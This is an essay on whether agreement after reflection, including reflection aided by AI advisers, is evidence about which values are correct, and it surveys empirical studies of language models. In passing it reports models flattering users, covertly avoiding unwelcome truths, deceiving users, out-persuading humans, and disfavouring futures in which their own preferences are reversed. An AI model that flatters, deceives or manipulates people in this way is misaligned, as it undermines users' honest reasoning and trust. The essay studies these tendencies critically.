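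The numbers in this example are illustrative. The observer begins with 20 per cent confidence in Miriam's view, or odds of one to four. She thinks agreement was 60 per cent likely if Miriam is right. Tom persuades her that agreement was 40 per cent likely even if Miriam is wrong, because people are so alike. The ratio of these two chances is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so her confidence rises only to about 27 per cent. If Miriam instead persuades her that agreement was only 5 per cent likely if Miriam is wrong, the ratio is 12 and her confidence rises to 75 per cent.

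We can imagine 100 disputes like this one. The person in Miriam's position is right in 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 end in agreement with her. She is wrong in the other 80. On Tom's estimate, 32 of those 80 also end in agreement with her, so she is right in 12 of the 44 disputes that end that way. On Miriam's estimate, only 4 of the 80 do, so she is right in 12 of the 16 that end in agreement with her.

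| | Tom's estimate | Miriam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement if Miriam is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of agreement if she is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 12 |
| Observer's confidence after agreement | 27% | 75% |
| Observer's confidence if people don't agree | 14% | 10% |

An observer who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should average them. This gives a 22.5 per cent chance of agreement if Miriam is wrong, and leaves the observer 40 per cent confident. It would be better to find out which estimate is closer to the truth, but repeating the exercise with similar people won't show this, because if Tom is right that human nature produced the first nine hundred, it will produce another nine hundred.

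The chance of agreement if Miriam is right is also uncertain. If moral truths are as strange and unwelcome as Forethought expects, people might be unlikely to accept even a correct value. Lowering the chance of agreement from 60 to 30 per cent would halve both likelihood ratios. Tom's would then be below 1, making the agreement slight evidence against Miriam.

### When a hundred reflectors count as three

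The Marquis de Condorcet's *jury theorem*, published in 1785, shows when agreement among many people can be evidence that they are right. If each member of a group chooses between two answers, each is more likely than not to choose correctly, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is. If each of three people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, it will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

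The theorem also works in reverse. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. We can sometimes check a jury's record later against a confession or a DNA test, but nobody has a list of correct values to check the reflectors against. Miriam and Tom can't tell from the size of the majority whether reflection makes people slightly better or slightly worse than chance at this question.

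Independence causes even more trouble. Two good thermometers in a room agree because the room has a certain temperature, and that kind of agreement does no harm. The harmful kind comes from errors that go together, for instance because the same factory set both thermometers two degrees too high. Write ρ for the correlation between two people's errors, with 0 meaning no connection and 1 meaning that they always err together. If each of *n* reports has an error with variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent reports would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting these equal gives the *effective number* of independent reports:

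*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A hundred reports with a correlation of 0.3 count for 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 reports | 100 reports | 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of reflectors never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people reflect. Suppose a single reflector's agreement is 1.5 times as likely if Miriam is right. If a hundred independent reflectors all agreed with her, the odds that she is right would be multiplied by about 400 million billion, enough to convince almost anybody. If the effective number is only 3.3, their agreement multiplies the odds by a little under four, and an observer who began 20 per cent confident that she is right would end up just short of 50 per cent. The formula is exact only for averages, so this is a rough guide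 to votes, but the difference is too large to depend on the details.

Nobody can measure ρ directly for values, since that would require knowing who was in error, but the factions can look for indirect evidence of it. If reflectors who grew up in the same town or read the same books agree much more often than those who didn't, something besides the truth is probably influencing their conclusions.

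They can also look at where people began. In the exercise, half of the thousand started in each faction. If all five hundred who began on Miriam's side stayed there, four hundred of Tom's five hundred must have changed their minds. That is much more impressive than if all thousand had started on her side and a hundred had left, though either way nine hundred would end up on her side.

### Other reasons people might agree

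Smith thought past moral debates gave grounds for hope, because argument had ended disagreements, such as the one over slavery, that once seemed as hard to resolve as today's. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, objects that moral views can converge from causes unrelated to good reasoning. A realist therefore needs further evidence that they converged for the right reasons. The factions face the same task with their thousand reflectors, and would have to consider at least five other causes of agreement.

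People share ancestors and, within a society, a culture. Nearly everyone believes that parents owe more to their own children than to a stranger's, and evolution easily explains why, since ancestors who cared for their own children left more descendants. We should therefore expect people to agree about this whether or not it is true. The factions could reduce the effect of culture by recruiting from societies that have had little contact with each other, but everyone they recruited would still share an evolutionary history. Including AI models wouldn't by itself solve this problem, because models trained on much the same human writing also share something like a culture.

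Some people agree because they would be worse off if they disagreed. Forethought notes that many countries abolished the slave trade under pressure from Britain, and that Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing a war. Counting each of these countries as a separate verdict would mean counting the verdicts of Britain and the victorious Allies many times. The factions can let their reflectors work alone and answer in secret. This protects the reflectors from pressure by others during the exercise, but it can't remove the influence of twenty years spent growing up among neighbours who all thought the same.

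Agreement may also show only that something is useful, as health is to both factions. To find out whether people value friendship for its own sake, the factions have to ask about friendships that bring no pleasure, help or reputation. The story of the man surrounded by actors reverses the test by keeping the pleasure and removing the friends, but people aren't very good at imagining one without the other.

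Agreement can result from who takes part and who stays to the end, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that after a year the thousand reflectors are evenly divided between those who lean towards pleasure and those who agree with Miriam, and many of the first group find the exercise tedious. If 400 of them go home, along with 50 of the others, then 450 of the remaining 550 agree with Miriam, or 82 per cent. The factions can prevent this fairly easily by writing down everyone's views at the start and continuing to ask for the views of people who leave.

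The rules for reflection might already assume the answer. A rule such as "count only what makes a difference to somebody's experience" assumes hedonism, though it sounds like advice about clear thinking. Miriam could build in her own view less obviously by telling people to trust their reactions to vivid stories. To check for this, each faction could write its own rules and they could run the exercise with each set. If people who followed Tom's rules still came to value friendship for its own sake, he would find it hard to dismiss the result, because he had chosen the rules he thought most likely to lead to the truth.

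None of these causes shows that Miriam is wrong, since a value can be useful, popular and natural to human beings and also be correct. The causes matter because they make it more likely that people would have agreed with her even if she were wrong, and she and Tom disagree about how likely that is.

### The spread of liberal values

One large historical test case is the steady spread of liberalism, which Huemer argues happened because liberalism is objectively correct. He defines liberalism broadly, as regarding people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. He puts the European murder rate at about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and about 3 today. Medieval governments executed people for stealing cabbages. In 1804 the sitting Vice President of the United States killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. No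 country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal everywhere.

Huemer thinks genes can't explain the change because it happened far too quickly. Racism in America, for example, didn't decline in the 1960s because of a genetic change. He thinks culture explains little by itself, because the changes in culture also need explaining. Cultures moved in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every part of the world, on war, murder, slavery, torture, execution, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation and empire. Even if slavery declined because it didn't suit industrial economies, he says, it would be a remarkable coincidence that torture and the exclusion of women from voting became less attractive in the same period.

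In Huemer's own explanation, reform happens in small steps. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice one of their society's mistakes. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had got used to Locke's view, later reformers could go further. He thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and often hold influential positions.

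Huemer admits that most people who oppose slavery today were taught to oppose it and didn't work it out for themselves. He compares this to his own belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which he accepts from scientists without knowing how they calculated it. Such a belief can be knowledge if the people who first reached it had a reliable method. This seems right, but it also means that the evidence comes from the reformers, and the billions of people who now reject slavery don't each add to it. Huemer claims that the reformers were better than others at seeing moral truth, but his critics doubt this.

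Forethought suggests that the trend towards liberal values was caused by industrial economies, trade and the fear of war, which would make the trend fairly likely whether or not those values are correct. It also considers the possibility that the trend was a single wave of change that might easily have led to different values. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian.

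Huemer's coincidence also looks less surprising because the nine trends weren't separate. Several leading American campaigners for women's suffrage had first campaigned against slavery. Colonial peoples who demanded independence appealed to the same democratic ideals that their rulers claimed to believe in. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the years after the Second World War. If each pair of trends had a correlation of, say, 0.5, the nine would count as fewer than two independent trends. People also dislike being inconsistent, so someone who has accepted that slaves are her equals will find it harder to defend denying women the vote. This would make the changes fit together even if there were no independent truth behind them.

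Wealth may have played a part as well. Huemer replies that aristocrats were rich and secure for centuries without becoming liberal. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, mentions a pattern that weakens this reply: rich societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine than poor ones, but within a society, rich people spend a smaller share than poor people. So a society's wealth can have effects that don't show up when comparing its rich and poor members. The post concludes that rising wealth fits the data on values much better than the slow discovery of moral truth. Huemer considers the idea that a whole society's wealth matters, but he objects only to a version in which people evolved to respond to it. Schools, cities and paid work could have the same effect without any such adaptation.

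The post adds that we have seen change rather than convergence, and some recent evidence supports this. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, a media release from the publisher Springer Nature, describes a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who analysed survey answers from over 400,000 people in 76 countries. Over the past 40 years, values may have become more different across the world but more similar within regions, with rich Western countries growing more distinct. One would expect this pattern if neighbours influence each other. It doesn't refute Huemer, since countries moving in the same direction at different speeds would also grow apart for a while, and 40 years is short compared with the centuries he has in mind.

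Even the direction of moral change is less clear than it looks from inside a liberal society. Forethought notes that factory farms, which didn't exist in 1900, now help supply the more than 70 billion land animals that people slaughter each year. It adds that moral progress has often depended on oppressed groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do. Moral progress also needn't imply moral realism. The book *Moral Teleology* defends the idea of progress, but explains it by cultural evolution and argues that realism can't account for it.

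Huemer's best point is that equality goes against biases we would expect both evolution and culture to produce, such as the belief that one's own group matters more. Agreement that goes against people's inclinations is less likely to arise by accident. But an outlook can go against old instincts and still help large trading societies run smoothly. So the spread of liberal values seems to be some evidence in their favour, with a likelihood ratio closer to Tom's 1.5 than to Miriam's 12. This evidence gives little support to either faction, because Tom and Miriam both oppose slavery and think everyone counts equally, and a liberal society could fill its schools with lessons in either bliss or mountaineering.

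### If people never agree

Agreement can't count in Miriam's favour unless a lack of agreement would have counted against her. The last row of the first table shows by how much. If people didn't come to agree with Miriam, an observer's confidence that she was right would drop from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent on Tom's estimate, and to about 10 per cent on Miriam's. Because Miriam's estimate makes agreement very unlikely unless she is right, an observer who accepts it should treat agreement as stronger evidence for her and a lack of agreement as stronger evidence against her.

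Those figures include every way of not agreeing with Miriam. If nine hundred people became hedonists, Tom's view would gain the support that Miriam's lost. If the thousand stayed evenly divided, both views might lose some support. For a realist, lasting disagreement under good conditions would suggest that human beings can't reliably find the truth about value by thinking. The realist could still insist that the truth exists, but Miriam and Tom would both have trouble explaining how they knew it. The result would be more drastic on Smith's theory, because there would be no facts of the kind he describes if people who had made no mistakes still wanted different things.

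How much a failure to agree shows depends on how good the reflection was. Huemer points out that people once had wildly different beliefs about the Earth too. In one Egyptian account, Sky and Moisture were its parents, and astronomers from Egypt to Japan took a very long time to agree on something better. If the thousand stopped after a month, their disagreement would be weak evidence of anything. If they understood each other's arguments and still disagreed after a century of work, Parfit's hope would be much harder to keep up. Williams would be less troubled, because he thought that disagreement needn't be something to overcome, and that a good explanation of how it arises can show that it was to be expected.

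The factions could also learn from how people disagreed. If people's conclusions varied by home country, culture would be the most likely cause, and the factions could try again with people who had lived in several places. If reflectors who read the same books in a different order reached opposite conclusions, chance would be a better explanation. And if people from every country split into the same two groups, and each group could describe the other's views fairly, the factions would know that more reflection of this kind was unlikely to produce agreement.

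## What experiments with AI-assisted reflection have found

Nobody has run anything close to the exercise with the thousand reflectors. Some researchers have watched people discuss divisive questions with help from a *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which learns by predicting text. Others have given many language models the same choices and measured how much their answers agree. Most of this work had other aims, such as calmer political discussion or safer AI, so it is only indirectly relevant to the dispute between Miriam and Tom.

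### People who deliberate with a machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements meant to express the group's view, the members criticised them, and the model revised them. More than 5,700 people took part. They tended to prefer the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together.

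Views moved closer, but it is harder to say why. People can sign the same statement without sharing a value, since Miriam and Tom could sign it for different reasons. The participants' own opinions moved too, which is more impressive. But members can learn from a group statement roughly where the others stand, as well as their arguments. Someone who moved towards it may have learned a good reason, or she may have noticed that she was outnumbered. Experimenters could separate these effects by showing some groups only a tally of opinions. A shift during a discussion also doesn't show what people will think a month later.

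Other researchers have used one-to-one chatbots to make political opinions less extreme, and have counted movement towards the middle of a rating scale as success. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, object that this measure is ambiguous. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a short chat may have reconsidered, grown tired of the conversation, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative. Similarly, if Miriam and Tom both drifted to the middle of a scale running from "only pleasure matters" to "achievement matters more", they would be closer together, but they might only have become less sure of their views.

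### A tool for disagreeing with

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER for disputes over issues such as abortion and war, where opponents often start from incompatible values and feel that their identity is at stake. The researchers don't expect agreement in such disputes and often don't think it would be appropriate. They want people to understand their own values better by arguing with someone who rejects those values, an idea they take from John Stuart Mill.

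If Tom used the tool on the question of pleasure, it would work roughly like this. He would pick a concrete version of the question, such as whether doctors may offer dying patients a drug that makes them happily forget their families. One AI agent would ask what he believes, why, and how strongly, then write a summary for him to confirm or correct. A second agent would use the summary to write a profile of an opponent, listing her core values and what she would never give up. A third would play this opponent and argue with Tom. Other agents would then analyse the transcript for points of agreement, moral themes and signs of how willing he was to admit uncertainty.

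The opponent's profile is fixed before the argument begins because a model that tends to please its user might otherwise gradually adopt Tom's vocabulary and concede too much. The arrangement would also leave a dated record of where Tom started and which objections he met. Miriam could examine that record, which she can't do with ten years of private thought.

We don't yet know whether the tool changes anyone's mind. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and mainly produced a list of risks, including that attacking a belief tied to a person's identity may strengthen it and that users may try to win. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say controlled experiments and longer studies are still needed to show whether conversations of this kind produce reflection, tolerance or entrenchment.

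They also worry about *belief offloading*, in which a person lets the machine partly form his moral beliefs. Tom might arrive with a loose feeling that people should be happy, read a summary of hedonism, and confirm it because it sounds like a better version of what he meant. He would then start the argument from a position the model had partly written. Because Llama 3 writes the summary, the opponent's arguments and the analysis, any blind spot it has about friendship could appear at every stage.

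### Models whose preferences grow alike

Researchers can ask AI models thousands of questions without respondent fatigue. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to indicate which outcome they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". Here, "prefer" means "tend to choose" and doesn't imply that the models have feelings.

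A model's answers can vary with the order of the options, so the researchers asked in both orders and worked with probabilities. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap between two utilities into a probability. If one outcome's average utility is 1 higher than another's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose it 84 per cent of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, the choices fit together as a single ranking. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular.

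Mazeika and colleagues then compared the models' utilities using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers follow the same pattern and −1 when they are opposite. The more capable two models were, as measured by a general knowledge test, the more similar their utilities tended to be, which the researchers call *utility convergence*. They suspect this happens because the models learned from much the same text.

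The models answered with a single letter and did no reflecting, so this result only resembles the convergence that Miriam hoped for. It compares different models, and none of them moved from one set of values to another. This is like surveying children and then a separate group of adults, and finding that the adults agree more. The adults may have thought harder, or they may have relied on the same sources.

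Cosine similarity can also hide important disagreements. If two models have equally strong preferences on 100 questions, agree on 90 and take opposite sides on the other ten, their cosine similarity is (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. Miriam and Tom would also score as similar if most of the questions were about things they both consider bad, such as wars, diseases and lost pets.

A coherent ranking can also be a bad one. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, which hardly anybody would defend. Larger models also ranked futures lower when their own strong preferences had been reversed in them. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show models resisting change. But the trait is unhelpful for reflection, because someone who dislikes the thought of changing her mind is less likely to find out that she should.

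### Choices and actions

Later work supports the finding that models' choices are orderly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and outcomes in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted rankings predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94 per cent. But when Zhou and Ackerman tried to use these preferences to make models work harder, they found no reliable effect, so the rankings may not reflect strong preferences.

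Models' preferences look less consistent when researchers ask for numbers instead of choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question could all come from one set of dollar values. No model's answers could, and some mismatches were large enough to reverse which of two offers a model seemed to prefer. This suggests that a model's values depend partly on how someone asks about them, but it doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, because the test didn't compare numerical answers with forced choices.

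In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between questions to answer, or between samples of professional work, and then begin the one they chose. They also gave the models free time, sometimes with only a blank page and sometimes with a computer and web access. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank things in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

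| What the models did | How far they agreed |
|---|---|
| Chose which type of question to answer | Median correlation about 0.79 |
| Chose which professional task to start | Correlations around 0.5 to 0.6, with some pairs near zero or slightly negative |
| Wrote an essay on anything they liked | 336 of 400 essays had a contemplative tone |
| Used free time with tools | Different models did different things, such as drawing fractals or reading astronomy news |

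The models agreed most when they only had to produce text and diverged when they could act. Wang and colleagues report a similar contrast in *Knowing But Not Doing*, a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues. It found that models' stated values were nearly identical, and much more alike than people's, but that their behaviour often departed from those values. If Miriam and Tom wanted to use models as evidence, they would have to decide whether to count what a model writes about friendship or what it does when friendship is at stake.

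These preferences were about work, not about what is valuable for its own sake, but one is still relevant. One of the clearest points on which all 20 models converged was that they tended to avoid questions asking for an ethical judgment, which is the kind of answer the factions need.

In a small experiment, an amateur researcher asked several models a moral question about enslaving an invented alien species, and called the evidence for convergence inconclusive.

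### A natural abstraction of good

Davidad, an AI safety researcher who writes under that name, makes a much bolder claim in *Dialogue*, an online conversation with Alfour about whether there is a *natural abstraction* of good. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it captures something real. The number seven is probably one, and "good manners" probably isn't. Davidad thinks leading models grasped the natural abstraction of good at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, rather than merely copying human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become good at strategy is to learn nearly every human concept, including moral ones, and find more coherent versions of them.

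Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, thinks that nobody, human or machine, has discovered what good is. In his view, our moral ideas work tolerably well in situations close to everyday experience but fail badly further away. Anyone who had discovered what good is, he argues, should be able to say what to do about abortion or embryo selection, or which constitutions are strictly better than others. He doesn't think models help much with these questions, and he finds that their answers contradict each other depending on how people phrase the question.

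Davidad and Alfour both accept that models often deceive their users. Davidad compares the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. He also compares goodness to integration, which is simple to define but takes many techniques to carry out, and he would expect aliens to have mostly the same techniques. Alfour replies that if morality were like that, people would by now have agreed on solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad could reply that people found the area of a circle centuries before they could define an integral, so a definition of goodness may also come late.

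Davidad and Alfour disagree about convergence much as the philosophers do. In *Dialogue*, davidad holds that people who keep exploring will eventually converge, even if their paths depend on which ideas happen to occur to them. Alfour answers that many great thinkers explored all their lives and didn't converge. Davidad agrees that convergence doesn't happen within a human lifetime, so his claim can't be checked on people.

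His evidence for the claim about models is harder to share than his arguments. He had lost confidence that there is a natural abstraction of good, and says he regained it over the past year by talking to language models about it. He thinks question-and-answer tests can't detect the concept at all, but that people who have spent more than a thousand hours with models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour replies that a thousand hours with anything changes people's associations and tastes, and even whose approval they imagine when they think.

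The experience that supposedly qualifies someone to judge is also the one that critics suspect of distorting his judgment, as with the bliss machine that Miriam thought would addict her and Tom thought she had to try. Davidad partly concedes this, since he recommends that some people avoid language models altogether. Vendrov writes in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either the models have fooled an unusually well-informed researcher, or he is right and the technical problem of making AI safe is nearly solved. A less dramatic possibility is that a model trained on everything people have written about goodness might discuss it so well that a thoughtful person recognizes his own best ideas in what it says, without being deceived or discovering anything new.

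Davidad makes predictions that could fail. For example, he expects much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas to have dissolved by 2032. Alfour says he would be impressed if people solved a few lasting moral disputes and the solutions became common knowledge, as long as chatbots hadn't talked everyone into them. It is hard to check whether chatbots talked people into a view, and this problem applies to every experiment in which people reflect with AI.

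### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement among models is less impressive because they have much in common. They learn from overlapping text, and companies then adjust them by similar methods, often by rewarding answers that human raters like. According to Wang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found in 2025 that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and argued that this kind of training rewards consensus and discourages variety.

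On questions with known answers, researchers can measure whether models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and models chose among the wrong ones at random, the figure would be about 33 per cent. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

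This weakens the most suggestive finding in *Utility Engineering*. More capable models have more similar preferences, but they also make similar mistakes, so growing agreement about values could come from shared error as well as from better judgment. This hardly matters for arithmetic, where anyone can check that the better models are usually right, but nobody can run that check on claims about the value of friendship. As with human reflectors, if twenty models' errors about values had a correlation of 0.5, their agreement would be worth less as evidence than that of two independent models.

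*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) considers four reasons a model might sound impartial about justice. The model might really reason without regard to who benefits, average the opinions in its training text, or repeat the outlook of the educated English-speaking professionals who wrote much of that text. Or its final training might have rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion. All four could produce nearly the same paragraph, so a reader can't tell from the paragraph which explanation is correct.

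Neuman proposes comparing models before and after their final training to find out why they favour the worst-off. If a model already does so when it has only learned to predict text, the tendency probably comes from the text. If the tendency appears later, it probably comes from the company's raters or rules. Wang and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they had no access to the earlier versions of their models. A preference present from the start could still be a common human error that the model learned from the text.

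### Flattery

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could spoil an experiment on reflection without anyone noticing. Tom asks whether the man surrounded by actors has lost anything, and reveals that he thinks not. The model says this is a subtle point that many people miss. Miriam asks the same model, and it tells her that her unease shows moral insight. Both think they have tested their views against a well-read critic, but they now disagree more than before.

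Newer models flatter less openly, but Wang and colleagues found a less obvious form of flattery, which they call *covert sycophancy*. When models could choose which question to answer, all 20 tended to avoid those where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Other things being equal, a model choosing between a question with a high risk of an uncomfortable truth and one without it picked the risky question only about one time in seven, on average. This tendency may not carry over to ordinary conversations, where the user chooses the question. If it does, a model might help Tom refine his theory for months without ever raising the case that would trouble him most.

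Sycophancy can bring people's views together as well as drive them apart. Suppose everyone in an experiment begins with a slight preference for real friendship, and the model encourages each of them separately. They will end up in firm agreement, and a researcher who looked only at the results might attribute that agreement to reflection when it came mostly from the model's encouragement.

### Persuasion

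The opposite danger is that a model that argues back will produce agreement by persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If an AI adviser is that persuasive, agreement among a thousand people who all talked to it may mainly be evidence of its persuasiveness.

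An adviser can persuade people without pressuring them, as a good teacher does. Tom shouldn't ignore a sound argument because a machine put it well, but he would worry about an adviser that could have led people just as easily to the opposite conclusion. Experimenters can test for this by randomly assigning people to advisers that argue for different sides. Suppose 80 per cent of people come to value friendship for its own sake after an adviser argues for that view, and 20 per cent do after it argues against. Their answers then depend mostly on which side the adviser took. If the figures are 80 and 70 per cent, the adviser's side made little difference, and something else is keeping people's opinions stable, perhaps human nature or the strength of the case for friendship.

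The swap has to use equally good advisers, which is hard to arrange if one side has better arguments. It also needs a later measurement. People who changed their minds for a reason can usually still give that reason months afterwards and defend it to someone who disagrees. Others who just went along with the conversation may have returned to their old view, or may remember only that the adviser was impressive. But a persuasive adviser can also teach people a bad argument that they remember perfectly.

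### What truly different starting points would require

None of these experiments recorded the values of several people or models whose values were opposed, let them reflect for a long time with every value open to revision, and then checked what they valued afterwards. The experiments on models compare their present preferences without asking them to reflect. The experiments on people record some changes of opinion, but mostly over short conversations about political questions on which both sides share many values.

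Experiments with people would first need to establish what they value before any AI system has helped them describe it. Researchers would ask each person for her views in her own words and ask about cases on which the two factions disagree, such as the man surrounded by actors. They would recruit convinced hedonists as well as people like Miriam, because undecided people have no initial position to change. Some participants would reflect with AI advisers, and others with human opponents or alone. Another group would consist of people who have had little contact with language models, as davidad suggests for other reasons, though such people are harder to find every year.

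The advisers would have to come from different developers and argue from fixed briefs, as in CONSIDER, so that they couldn't adapt to each participant. Months later, an interviewer who didn't know which adviser a participant had used would ask her again about her values and reasons. If hedonists and their opponents had moved towards the same view with every kind of adviser, including those that argued against it, flattery and persuasion wouldn't explain the result very well, though shared human nature still could.

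Researchers can choose what AI models learn from, but models trained on separate collections of human writing could still share the influence of human nature. One model could learn from Chinese writing and another from European writing, both from centuries when the two regions had little contact. But today's leading models learn from trillions of words, and models trained on these much smaller collections would probably reason badly. Adding enough text to fix this would make the collections overlap.

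Researchers could more easily start with one trained model, make two copies, and train one towards hedonism and the other towards Miriam's values. They could then check that the copies really disagreed and let them reflect, without rewarding either for agreeing or for keeping its views. If the copies came to agree, this would show little, because what they learned before the split might have led them to the same values. But if they still disagreed after long and careful reflection, despite having nearly everything else in common, that would be fairly strong evidence against the idea that reflection has a broad basin of attraction.

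With any model, researchers would have to find out whether it was applying a principle or repeating a familiar answer. Neuman suggests describing invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, and giving each a size, income and state of health. If a model's judgment changes when the Orins are replaced by a real religious or racial group in otherwise identical circumstances, the model was responding to the label. The language of the question may matter too. A commenter on *Dialogue* reports that earlier versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave more moralistic answers about drug use when people asked in Russian. A single model may therefore start from different views in different languages, and an inexpensive first experiment would be to test whether longer reflection makes its answers in those languages converge.

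## Whether equally capable AI advisers restore the symmetry

Suppose that, instead of waiting for experiments like these, the achievement faction acquires an AI adviser that reasons about ethics better than any living philosopher. After a long investigation, the adviser reports that friendship and accomplishment are good in themselves. This gives Miriam an advantage over Tom, but the advantage seems to disappear a month later, when the pleasure faction acquires an equally capable adviser.

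1. An AI adviser could give one faction better grounds for its values than its rivals have.
2. If every faction has an equally capable adviser, no faction has this advantage.
3. So the factions are level again, and none of them has better grounds than the others.

Premise 2 is about how capable the factions' advisers are, but the conclusion is about what the factions learn from them. Suppose two astronomers disagree about whether a planet has a moon, and they buy identical telescopes. If there is a moon, both will see it, and the one who denied it will have lost the argument, so the telescopes will have ended the symmetry between them. Equally capable advisers might also end the symmetry between Miriam and Tom, if there is anything to discover about values and the advisers are free to discover it.

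### Equal in what respect

Two factions with "equally good AI" might have *equal access*, meaning each can use an adviser as much as the other can. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, in which versions of that person think for millions of years from different starting points. If Miriam could run billions of these and Tom only a hundred, he would be at a disadvantage even with the same model.

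The AI advisers might have *equal capability*, meaning that they reason equally well. Researchers would have to judge this mostly from questions with known answers, such as math problems. Two advisers could therefore get the same score on every available test and still differ in how well they reason about friendship.

Equally capable advisers may not be equally open to revising their views. Suppose Miriam's adviser is free to conclude that she is wrong, while Tom's has to treat "only pleasure matters" as settled. If each adviser then endorses its own faction's view, Miriam has somewhat better grounds for hers, because only her adviser could have decided otherwise.

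*Equal trust* exists when Tom has as much reason to believe Miriam's adviser as she has to believe his. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, compares choosing which AI systems to rely on with choosing which of many human experts to trust. If Miriam publishes her adviser's instructions and full transcripts and Tom publishes only a one-page summary, an observer can check her adviser's conclusions much more thoroughly than his.

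The argument requires all four, since a difference in any of them could give one faction better grounds. But even together they wouldn't be enough, because a perfectly fair investigation can still support one side.

### Four ways it could turn out

| What happens | What there is to learn | Who learns it | Does the symmetry hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adviser starts from its faction's values and endorses them | That a clever advocate can defend both views | Mostly each faction, about its own view | Yes |
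| Open-ended advisers with different starting points agree | That one view attracts capable reasoners from both sides | Everyone who can check the advisers | No, if agreement was less likely without the view being correct |
| Open-ended advisers disagree | Where the two views part, and that cleverness doesn't remove the difference | Both factions and the observer | Usually |
| One faction has a stronger adviser that its rivals cannot check | Possibly a great deal | Only the faction that owns it | Yes for the observer, perhaps not for the owner |

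Suppose first that each faction trains its adviser on its own values and would have retrained it if it had wavered. Miriam's adviser was then nearly certain to endorse friendship whether or not friendship matters for its own sake. An observer therefore learns almost nothing from its endorsement, or from the one Tom gets from his adviser. The factions may still benefit, since an adviser might find a contradiction in Miriam's principles and show her how to repair it. An observer who thought hedonism was simply a muddle might also learn that it isn't, but she learns the same sort of thing about both views.

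Now suppose the advisers start from their factions' values but may give them up. After a long investigation, both conclude that real friendship is worth having apart from any pleasure it brings. Tom would find this hard to dismiss, because he chose his adviser, it began as a hedonist, and he can read the steps by which it changed its view. The observer has a reason to favour Miriam, unless the advisers agree only because they share their makers' mistakes, as current models often do. If both advisers had ended up as hedonists, the observer would have had the same reason to favour Tom.

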